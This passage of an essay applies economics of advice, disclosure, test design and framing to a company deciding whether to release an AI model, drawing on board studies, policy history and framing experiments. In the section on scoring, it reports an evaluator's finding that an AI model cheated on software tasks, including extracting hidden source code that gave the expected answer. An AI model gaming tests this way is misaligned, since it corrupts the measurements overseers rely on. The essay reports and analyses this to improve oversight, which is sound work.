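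A board committee may well fall outside it. Its members know each other and can ask for a show of hands before the formal vote, change the order of business and trade votes. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy report an experiment in which a committee voted on a known series of proposals, sometimes in an order the chair had chosen. Members agreed to support each other's proposals, which favoured proposals that came up early, and they did so even when the chair arranged the order to suit herself. They did little to punish her, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

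### Recommending what looks best

A chief executive who can amend proposals and set the default still depends on staff to tell her which option is best. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) found in *Pandering to Persuade* that she may get bad advice even from an adviser who ranks the projects exactly as she does. In their model, the adviser gets nothing if she rejects every project, while she has a fallback of some value to her. His advice is cheap talk, meaning that he loses nothing by giving it and she can't check it.

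In their example, project A is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and project B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Each project is worth the same to the adviser and the decision-maker, but only the adviser knows the true values. B is worth more on average, at 5 compared with 4 for A.

Suppose the adviser always recommends the better project. If he recommends A, the decision-maker knows it is worth 7, because B would be better if A were worth 1. If he recommends B, she knows A is worth 1, but B could be worth 4 or 6, so she expects B to be worth 5. Recommending A is therefore more persuasive than recommending B, although B is better on average. Che and colleagues call A "conditionally better-looking".

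Honest advice works if the decision-maker's fallback is worth 5 or less, because she will then accept either recommendation. If it is worth 5.2, she would refuse B, so the adviser, who would rather have a project worth 1 than nothing, is tempted to recommend A even when B is better.

The adviser can't recommend A every time, or the decision-maker would stop believing him. They can settle into a pattern in which he recommends the better project, except that when A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, he recommends A a third of the time. This makes a recommendation of B more persuasive, because he makes it less often when B is worth only 4. She accepts every recommendation of A and one in four recommendations of B.

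This hurts both the adviser and the decision-maker. She sometimes takes a project worth 1 instead of her fallback worth 5.2, and she usually turns B down when it is worth 6. Her average payoff is 5.75, whereas with a fallback worth 5 she would have received honest advice and averaged 6. The better fallback has made her worse off by making the advice less honest, while in the referendum model a better default protects the decision-maker from the proposer. If the fallback is worth more than 5.5, she ignores the adviser.

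In the release case, the chief executive's fallback is to postpone, and a product manager who gets credit only if something ships is in the adviser's position. A safety team that mainly wants to prevent an unrestricted release can be in the same position. It has a reason to recommend whichever safeguard will sound most convincing, even if its own tests favour another.

She could avoid the problem by letting the adviser decide, since he would always choose the better project and she would get 6 on average. This works only because he agrees with her about the projects. A product manager who also preferred riskier launches would be a worse person to delegate to. Che and colleagues show that if she keeps the decision, even the best rule she could commit to in advance only reduces pandering. The problem would disappear if she could see what the recommended project was worth, so evidence she can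 check helps her more than a longer list of options.

### Boards that see one option

Corporate boards seldom see more than one option. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) examines the minutes of board and committee meetings at companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards received only one option on 99 per cent of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive 3.3 per cent of the time. They asked for further information or an update on 8 per cent of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1 per cent.

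The working paper's abstract gives the number of companies as eleven. NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary from the American research organisation that issued the paper, gives it as nine, with a year of minutes from each. The minutes covered 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates, and recorded everything said, including sensitive matters.

The 99 per cent figure exaggerates how little choice the boards had, because it covers every issue they discussed. According to NBER, they received updates more often than they made decisions, and an update, such as a report on last quarter's sales, needs no alternatives. The remaining 1 per cent is about 25 items. If all of those were decisions, and only a quarter of the items in the sample called for a decision, the boards still had a choice of proposals in only about 4 per cent of their decisions.

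One explanation is that management controls these boards by showing them no other options. Another is that the chief executive consults the directors before the meeting, drops what they would refuse and brings the version they have already agreed to. The directors have then helped to choose the option before it reaches the board, much as ministers shape drafts when officials anticipate their reactions. The 3.3 per cent figure can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts disagreement at the vote, by which time a chief executive may already have given way.

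In the sample, larger boards were less likely to approve the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives may find it harder to persuade the directors of a large board before the meeting. Larger boards were also less often unanimous, but this is weaker evidence for that explanation, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

The directors also had power over the chief executives. Four chief executives left during the period, and the minutes show that the board forced out at least two of them, which nobody could have learned from public information. A chief executive who knows this can happen has good reason to find out what directors think before making a proposal to them. Four departures are too few to show how common forced departures are.

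However, the directors didn't arrive with all the information they wanted. About once every two meetings, they asked for more. In 63 per cent of meetings, they asked for information, took an initiative or failed to vote in line with the chief executive. The minutes therefore suggest that the directors had a say in many proposals but still depended on management for their facts.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had one year of data from a few government-controlled companies in one country, whose directors had weaker financial incentives than directors of private firms. They argue that these boards resemble others, citing interviews, mostly with directors of listed American companies, that describe similar behaviour.

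### Cuba, Afghanistan and the Federal Reserve

Some decisions about war and interest rates have left better records of how the options changed beforehand. In October 1962, after the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and his advisers discussed several responses. *How bureaucrats shape political decisions* (Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew, 2021) retells the story from Graham Allison's 1971 study of the crisis. Kennedy preferred a limited air strike on the missiles, but the Air Force told him that this was impossible and that any strike would have to be massive. He chose a naval blockade instead, and it succeeded. Civilian experts later found that a limited strike would have been realistic.

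Kennedy accepted the Air Force's account of what was possible, but he rejected the only kind of strike that it left open. If he would have ordered the limited strike had he known it was possible, the Air Force did steer him, but to the blockade rather than the attack it had described. Staff who remove one option from a long list can't control which of the others the decision-maker will take, whereas the superintendent in the referendum model leaves voters only one alternative.

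It is less certain that he would have ordered the strike. Even a feasible strike could have missed some of the missiles or killed Soviet soldiers, so he might still have chosen the blockade.

In 2009, President Obama refused the options his commanders gave him. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, offered three options for adding troops, of roughly 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000, and favoured the middle one. The smallest would not have supported the campaign McChrystal wanted to fight, and the largest was more than the army could easily supply, so only the middle option was a serious proposal. Over about three months of meetings, Obama sent his advisers back to revise the plans. In December, he announced that he would send 30,000 more troops and begin to withdraw them in July 2011.

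Obama redrew the options and added a date for withdrawal, which his commanders had not offered. Yet the number of troops he chose was much closer to 40,000 than to either of the other two figures they had offered, and allies were expected to add several thousand more. The commanders may have influenced him by choosing the numbers he started from, or he may have agreed with much of their reasoning. He could redraw the options because he was willing to spend three months on it while the existing forces remained in place.

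Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, draft several versions of the statement the committee might issue. The versions, usually labelled A, B and C, range from looser to tighter policy. The committee generally adopts the middle one, often after changing some of the wording.

The committee mostly accepts a middle option that its own members have helped to redraw, so staff don't choose the policy by deciding what goes there. The chair has usually discussed that option with staff beforehand, and the other members see the drafts early enough to comment. Members can also change the text at the meeting, so staff who put their own favourite in the middle would gain little unless the committee already found it acceptable.

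The chair has more to gain from the arrangement than the staff do. A member who wants a different policy has to argue against a version the chair already supports, much as a director does when a chief executive brings a single proposal to the board. But the other members have their own economists, and alternatives A and C give a dissenter a worked-out text to propose. The Federal Reserve also publishes the drafts and transcripts after about five years, so outsiders can then compare what the staff offered with what the committee chose.

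## Choosing what to test and what to report

In Che and colleagues' model, the adviser ranks the projects exactly as the decision-maker does and still gives her bad advice. Staff whose aims differ from hers have more reason to mislead her. Whether they succeed depends on what she can check, whether she can tell that something is missing, and how much she knows about how they tested the AI model.

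### Advice that cannot be checked

Suppose that, in the release case, the head of the safety team tells the chief executive that the model is "quite dangerous" but shows her no results. This is cheap talk. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks job applicants how good they are. They will all say they are good, so the employer learns nothing. But if an adviser wants exactly what his listener wants, she can believe him. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens between these extremes.

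Economists usually explain the model with its "uniform-quadratic" case. Applied to the release, it starts with a level of danger, m, that only the safety team knows. It can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. The chief executive chooses how tightly to restrict the release, y, on the same scale. She wants the restrictions to match the danger, while the team wants them tighter than that by a fixed amount, b, which she knows. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants:

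Chief executive's loss = (y − m)²

Safety team's loss = (y − m − b)²

Let b be 0.1. If the chief executive believed any number the team gave her, the team would report 0.4 when the danger was 0.3 and get the restrictions it wanted. But she would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the team would add more, and she could not trust any exact figure.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose "low" means a danger between 0 and 0.3, and "high" means anything above that. The decision-maker sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the team would like restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The team prefers 0.15 when the danger is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above. It has no reason to lie, because calling a low danger high would bring restrictions that even the team thinks are too tight.

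Under Crawford and Sobel's condition, N different messages can carry information only when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. When b is 0.1, this value is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the team can use at most two. When b is 0.25 or more, even two messages fail the condition, so the chief executive ignores the team and sets the restrictions at 0.5.

A product team that wants restrictions 0.1 looser than she does can also send only "low" and "high", but its dividing line is at 0.7. She therefore learns most when advisers speak against their known leanings. "Low" from the safety team or "high" from the product team narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while each team's more predictable message leaves a range of 0.7.

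The safety team doesn't get tighter restrictions on average, because the chief executive allows for its leaning. Across all levels of danger, the restrictions average 0.5, as they would if she knew the exact danger. But they fit each model less well, which hurts the team as well as her. The team's average loss is about 0.04, compared with 0.01 if it could bind itself to report the exact danger.

This depends on her being suspicious enough. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had people play versions of the game for money. Compared with the theory's predictions, advisers revealed more of the truth and listeners relied on them more. People who trust an adviser too much can be led toward the choice he prefers, although the advice in these games was also more informative than predicted.

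In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) asked whether a boss in this position should delegate the decision. If the chief executive lets the safety team choose, the restrictions always differ from her ideal by b, but they are based on the exact danger. The table compares her average loss when she decides after hearing the team's advice with her loss when she delegates.

| Difference in aims (b) | Most messages that can carry information | Her loss if she listens and decides | Her loss if she delegates |
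|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.083 | 0.09 |

In this example, the boss does better to delegate until b reaches about 0.29, even though advice becomes worthless at a lower value. More generally, Dessein found that a boss should delegate unless the difference in aims is large compared with her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off than full delegation, because the subordinate adjusts his proposals to avoid a veto. Dessein's boss delegates to use what her subordinate already knows, whereas the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model delegates to make her subordinate work harder.

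The case for delegating depends heavily on the assumption that the gap between what the two sides want is fixed. A product team that wants an unrestricted launch however dangerous the model is would set y at 0 every time. The chief executive's average loss would then be 0.33, four times her loss if she ignored the team and chose 0.5. Before she delegates, she needs to know that the staff's choice would change with the evidence.

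### Evidence that staff can withhold

An expert who reads the safety team's log can check what happened in each attempt, so the log isn't cheap talk. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical studies of communication either treat messages as unverifiable or assume that people can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman and Milgrom began the work on withholding with separate papers in 1981.

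Suppose the product team has a safety score for the model, from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The team wants to launch, and the chief executive knows it has the score. It can show her the score or say nothing. If she took silence to mean an average score, 50, a team with a 70 would show it to her. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so a team with a 40 would show its score too. The same reasoning repeats until only a team with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this unravelling. The chief executive can learn the score without demanding it, as long as she assumes the worst when the team says nothing.

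A safety team that wants a delay would not welcome a finding that the model is safe. If the team presents no evidence of danger, the decision-maker should conclude that it found none.

But she can draw these conclusions only if she knows that the staff have the evidence and can show it at no cost, and knows which decision they want. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines what happens when the staff may have no evidence. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the product team has finished the safety test, and the chief executive can't tell whether it has. A team with a score below 33 now keeps quiet and hopes she thinks the test is unfinished. Half of the silent teams have no score, and their models would score 50 on average. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. When she hears nothing, her best guess is therefore 33, which is higher than any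 score a team is hiding.

If the chance that the team has a score rises to 96 per cent, the team can hide only scores below 17. The chief executive could therefore protect herself by requiring staff to register every test before they start it, even if she never reads most of the results. She would then know when staff had started a test but not reported a score. In the release case, a register would list the new step-by-step technique and show that the team stopped after 30 attempts, which the slide left out.

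Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are suspicious enough of silence. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver, who knew that the sender always had the number, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should stay silent, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

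The senders instead disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. A sender with a 2 gains from silence if the receiver will guess 2.5. The senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average. Receivers kept making this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback on the numbers that senders had withheld. Chief executives are likely to make the same mistake, because a company releases few models a year and they may never discover what a memo left out.

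Staff may also withhold evidence even when they share the decision-maker's goals. Müller (2022), in *Information Aggregation in Political Decision Making*, ran an online experiment in which people shared evidence with automated players, some of which gave too much weight to evidence for what they already believed. When participants learned how the players would treat the evidence, some hid pieces that they expected the players to misread. A safety team might leave out a reassuring result for the same reason, if it thinks the chief executive will make too much of it. If she would have released the model after seeing the result, leaving it out still steers her decision.

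### Designing the test

Staff can limit what a decision-maker learns without hiding anything, by studying the question in less detail. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) extends the cheap talk model by letting the adviser decide how closely to study the question before he gives advice. If less detailed research takes fewer resources, he will report everything he learns, because he has no reason to spend resources on a finding he would then withhold. The decision-maker gets a complete report of a study that was too coarse, and she could not get the detail she needed even by demanding every file the staff had.

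*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an adviser can gain by choosing the test, even if he must report every result. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge knows how he did it, and neither has private information. Even so, the prosecutor gets the judge to convict twice as many defendants as are guilty.

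The same numbers can be applied to AI models. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are dangerous and 70 are safe, and nobody can tell which are which without a test. The chief executive halts a release if the chance of danger is 50 per cent or more. She would release every model if there were no test, since the chance of danger is only 30 per cent. With a perfect test, she would halt the 30 dangerous models.

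A safety team that wants as many halts as possible designs a test that flags all 30 dangerous models and 30 of the 70 safe ones. The chief executive knows that half of the flagged models are safe, but a 50 per cent chance of danger is enough for her to halt, so she halts all 60. The team can't get more halts than this, because if it flagged even one more safe model, the chance of danger among flagged models would fall below 50 per cent and she would release them all.

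Nobody has deceived her, but she is indifferent between a halt and a release with a 50 per cent chance of danger, so she gains nothing on average from using the test to halt the 60. A perfect test would have prevented both the dangerous releases and the needless halts. If she would have ordered a more informative test given the choice, the team steered her, even though it knew no more about any model than she did.

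Testers who want models released can do the same to a more cautious executive. Suppose she releases a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is 10 per cent or less. Since 30 of every 100 models are dangerous, she would release none without a test. The testers design a test that passes all 70 safe models and, on average, 7.8 of the 30 dangerous ones. Dangerous models then make up 10 per cent of those that pass, so she releases about 78 of the 100 models, although only 70 are safe.

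The table shows how many models in 100 she halts, on average, depending on how cautious she is and who designs the test.

| Her rule | No test | Perfect test | Test designed to get halts | Test designed to get launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt if the chance of danger is 50% or more | 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Release if the chance of danger is 10% or less | 100 | 30 | 100 | 22 |

When staff already like what an executive would decide without evidence, the best test for them is one from which she learns nothing. With such a test, launch-minded testers get all 100 releases from the less cautious executive, and safety-minded testers get 100 halts from the cautious one. An executive should therefore worry most about a weak test when its designers would be happy with the decision she would make without a test.

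The model's assumptions are demanding. The chief executive must know how often the test flags safe models and passes dangerous ones, and she must draw the right conclusion from those rates. If she wrongly thought that a flag always meant danger, the safety team could flag all 100 models and she would halt every one. The staff must also commit to the test before they see the results. If they can quietly drop a result or run the test again, she again faces the problem of withheld evidence. They also need to know what level of danger she will tolerate and be able to adjust the test's errors to match it. Real testers control these errors much less precisely, usually by changing the score at which they count a model as dangerous or the mix of attempts they make.

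In the release case, a competent team might have chosen a different mix of techniques and reported a very different figure that was just as correct. If the team had spent half of its 400 attempts on the step-by-step technique, and the technique had still worked 30 per cent of the time, the model would have given usable help in about 15 per cent of attempts instead of 3. If the team had never tried the technique, the figure would have been 0.8 per cent.

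*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) studied how people behave when they can choose a reporting rule in advance. A computer drew a ball, which had a one-in-three chance of being red and was otherwise blue. The sender chose how to report each colour and earned money if the receiver guessed red. The receiver earned money for a correct guess. The researchers varied the chance that the sender could secretly change the rule after seeing the ball. In one version senders could say anything, and in another they could stay silent but not lie.

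The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects in the two versions. When senders can say anything, a binding rule makes their messages more believable, so receivers learn more. When senders can't lie, receivers already learn a lot by being suspicious of silence. A binding rule then lets senders mix good and bad cases, as the prosecutor does, so receivers learn less. The players' behaviour changed in the predicted direction in both versions.

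But many senders didn't make full use of their ability to commit. They revealed too much when they couldn't lie and too little when they could. As a result, receivers learned more from senders who couldn't lie, even where the theory predicts no difference. The experiment suggests that few people will design a test as cleverly as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. It also gives a decision-maker a reason to insist on evidence she can check, even from staff who have promised to follow a fixed procedure.

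### How much the scoring can matter

Staff make further choices after the test is over, when they decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an unusually clear example from its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts.

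METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
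|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same attempts by the same model. It seems wrong to give a model credit for cheating, since it hasn't done the task. But counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. And if the worry is that a model might break into computer systems, the decision-maker also needs to know how good it is at exploiting a test environment.

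The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the results of a few attempts can change the upper estimates substantially.

METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Readers of METR's post can see how much the result depends on the scoring, which they could not see from a slide with only one figure. Staff who wanted a launch could have shown only 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and staff who wanted a delay could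 have shown only "over 270 hours", or nearly seven working weeks.

Anthropic's index of research automation raises the question of who should do the scoring. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own models perform. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

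Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The models worked from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A model might overrate work done by models like itself, or take a confident message about a task as proof that AI did most of it. It might also miss help that nobody wrote down. Nobody can tell from the index alone whether such errors make it too high or too low. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If people rated a sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings, their ratings would show how far human and model judgments differ.

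Any index of this kind also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks, but each of those takes a tenth as long as each of the others, AI leads 26 per cent of the work by task count but only about 3 per cent by hours.

A sound index can still measure the wrong thing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR objected that the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A board that asked only whether AI could do the research alone might be told "no" every quarter while the pace of research doubled. METR also doubted some of the survey evidence, because its earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get.

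METR later tried to measure the pace of improvement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's finding, published in November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is compatible with the 26 per cent figure, which describes who does the work rather than how quickly the results improve. But an executive who saw only one of the two figures might well decide differently depending on which it was.

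### Rival advisers

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition between advisers can lead even a decision-maker who isn't suspicious enough to realise they are withholding evidence to the choice she would make if fully informed. The advisers must have the same evidence, she must be able to check what they show her, and their interests must be opposed enough that one of them always gains by revealing what the others leave out. In the release case, the safety team's opponents would tell her that the safeguards held in 97 per cent of attempts, and its supporters would tell her about the technique that worked in 30 per cent.

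For this to work, the product team has to be able to read the safety team's log. Otherwise, the chief executive will hear evidence from the safety team but only opinion from the product team. Competition also fails when both teams have a reason to stay silent. For example, if both helped set up a test environment that turned out to be faulty, neither may want to tell her. Neither team can produce results from a test that nobody ran, although a rival with enough time and computing power could run it.

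Rival advisers can sometimes help a chief executive even when she can't check what they say. Müller cites Battaglini (2002), who found that a decision-maker can learn everything from two or more biased advisers if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose she must decide both how soon to release the model and how much to spend on monitoring it. If one adviser disagrees with her only about the date and another only about the spending, she can rely on the first about the spending and the second about the date. This method fails if both advisers disagree with her about the same question, even in opposite directions. She therefore can't use it with a safety team and a product team that argue only about how tightly to restrict a release, and her best option is to make them show their evidence.

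### Thresholds fixed in advance

If the company decides before testing which result will require extra safeguards, the staff can't choose a convenient standard once they know how the model did. Before testing, neither those who want a launch nor those who want a delay can be sure which standard will favour them, so they have more reason to choose a sensible one.

A threshold does little to constrain testers who can still choose how to run the test. Suppose the company had decided to block any release if the model gave usable help in more than 5 per cent of attempts. The release-case model would have passed with 3 per cent, but it would have failed with 15 per cent if the team had spent half its attempts on the new technique. The threshold may even make the test easier to rig, because the testers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model need to know how much danger the executive will tolerate, and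 they can learn this from a published threshold. The company therefore also has to fix the number of attempts, the choice of techniques and the scoring. It might require, for example, that no single technique succeed in more than 5 per cent of 300 attempts.

Rules that tight can go wrong when the model does something nobody expected. METR applied its existing rule that cheating counts as failure to GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't think the resulting 11.3 hours was a sound measure of the model's ability. A company that followed such a rule mechanically could approve a model based on a number its own testers distrusted. But letting the testers set the number aside gives them back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove. One compromise is to let staff depart from the rule only if they also report the original result and explain their reasons.

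Vague wording leaves room for discretion too. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that on her reading of the policy and of METR's November findings, the company had already crossed it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.) The post puts METR's estimate of the increase at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone has to decide how large an increase counts as dramatic, and staff who decide after seeing the data have much the same freedom as they would without a threshold.

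### Outside testers

An outsider has less to gain from a launch or a delay than the company's own staff, and can sometimes get them to correct their work. After reviewing the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with changes the two had discussed. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see which criticisms the revision was meant to answer. The updated review alone would have left out some of the original weaknesses.

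But outside testers usually work on terms that the company sets. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

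For its November assessment, METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the removals and to say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

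Because METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, readers know that the evidence exists. That removes the doubt that protects a silent team in Dye's model, where readers can't tell whether the team has any evidence. Readers still can't draw the inference Grossman and Milgrom describe, that silence means bad news, because Anthropic has a reason to keep the details secret whether they are alarming or reassuring.

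These redactions need not affect the company's own decision-makers as much as they affect the public, because a chief executive or board committee can ask for the full evidence, and trade secrets are no reason to refuse them. Whether decision-makers benefit from the testing depends on who hires the testers, who chooses what they examine and who receives their report. If the safety team or the product team controls all three, it can pick testers who share its outlook or condense their findings into one word in a table. NDTV reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Working without payment removes one reason to please a company, but a tester that wants to be invited back may still be reluctant to offend the people who control its access.

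Anthropic says it will bring evaluators from several outside organisations into the company and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could see which tests the staff ran, stopped early or never started. A board could learn far more from them than from testers who receive a finished model and a list of questions, if the evaluators can report to the board without going through the staff whose work they are checking.

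## The wording and format of the evidence

Even evaluators who report directly to a board must choose how to word their findings. In the release case, the safety team could write that the safeguards held in 97 per cent of attempts or that they failed in 3 per cent. Both sentences give the board the same information, since each figure follows from the other. If the choice between them still changes the decision, staff have influence that no disclosure rule can remove.

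### One fact, two wordings

Researchers use the term equivalence framing for describing one fact in two ways that imply each other, such as "the safeguards held in 97 per cent of attempts" and "the safeguards failed in 3 per cent of attempts". Emphasis framing means choosing which of several true facts to stress. "One technique beat the safeguards in 30 per cent of attempts" is also true, but the chief executive couldn't have worked it out from the 3 per cent figure. She may be quite right to change her mind when she learns this, but she has less excuse for changing it when only the wording of the same fact changes.

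The best-known test is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Most people chose the certain programme. When others read the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, most chose the gamble.

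Logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started full, and that listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer this. A chief executive who reads "failed in 3 per cent" may likewise infer that the team thinks 3 per cent is a lot. It is then sensible for her to respond to the wording, unless the team chose it to mislead her.

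### Experiments with politicians and officials

People who make important decisions for a living respond to wording too. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, which cover 154 of them, 41 per cent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80 per cent when they read about deaths. Among ordinary citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent. The politicians were also more inclined than citizens to stick with a policy presented as the status quo. Staff may therefore win support for an option just by calling it the current plan.

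Wording also affected doctors' preferences in an older experiment on lung cancer treatment. Surgery offered a better chance of living for years than radiation did, but some patients died during the operation or soon after. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, found that about 16 per cent of doctors preferred radiation when they saw survival rates, compared with about half when they saw death rates.

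These experiments show that wording can matter, but not that staff use it to steer decisions. Blom-Hansen and colleagues point out that officials can shape politicians' decisions through policy information only if officials are willing to use it for that purpose, politicians rely on the information officials give them, and its presentation affects what politicians want. The researchers tested all three conditions with politicians and officials from five political systems.

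Few officials will openly admit to manipulating a minister, so the researchers used a list experiment. Some officials see a list of harmless statements, while others see the same list plus a controversial one about using information to influence politicians. Each official says only how many statements he agrees with, and nobody can tell which. If the average were 1.8 with the short list and 2.3 with the long one, about half the officials would agree with the extra statement. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

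For the second condition, the researchers showed politicians an online board with pieces of information from several sources and recorded which ones they opened, because politicians might hide their dependence on officials if asked directly. For the third, the researchers randomly varied how they presented information and compared politicians' preferences.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues found support for all three conditions. Officials were generally willing to use information to influence decisions, politicians relied on the information officials supplied, and its presentation changed what politicians preferred. These findings make it plausible that officials influence decisions through information in ordinary government. But officials' willingness to influence decisions doesn't show how often they do so, and politicians who click on an official's figures may not follow his advice.

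An experiment with 1,406 Italian local politicians tested how much presentation matters. They read about school meals and chose how much to change the lunch fee to pay for improvements, from a cut of 5 per cent to a rise of 10 per cent. Some read that 90 per cent of the meals met national standards, some that 10 per cent did not, and some read both figures.

Politicians who read only about the failures wanted an average rise of 4.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for those who read only about the successes. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much the politicians disagreed with one another.

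The experiment also tested emphasis framing. Politicians who read that the improvements would make the food healthier and more ethically produced wanted to raise fees by about 0.6 percentage points more than those who read no such argument. Arguments about efficiency or parents' fears had no clear effect. Together, all the differences in presentation accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

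When politicians saw the figures in a pie chart instead of a sentence, the argument about healthier food had no detectable effect, perhaps because the chart made it obvious that most meals were already good enough. The researchers made many comparisons, so this result may be due to chance. A chart can also obscure what matters, and critics say the charts engineers showed before the space shuttle Challenger launched did this.

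Framing effects complicate the definition of steering. If a decision-maker's choice depends on the wording, giving her all the staff's information doesn't settle what she would have chosen. The best benchmark is probably her choice after reading both wordings. The Italian politicians who saw both figures wanted a rise of 3.8 per cent. Compared with that, seeing only the failure figure shifted the choice by about 0.7 points, while seeing only the success figure made no clear difference. Printing both figures is therefore a simple protection, and a chief executive can insist on it without knowing anything about the tests.

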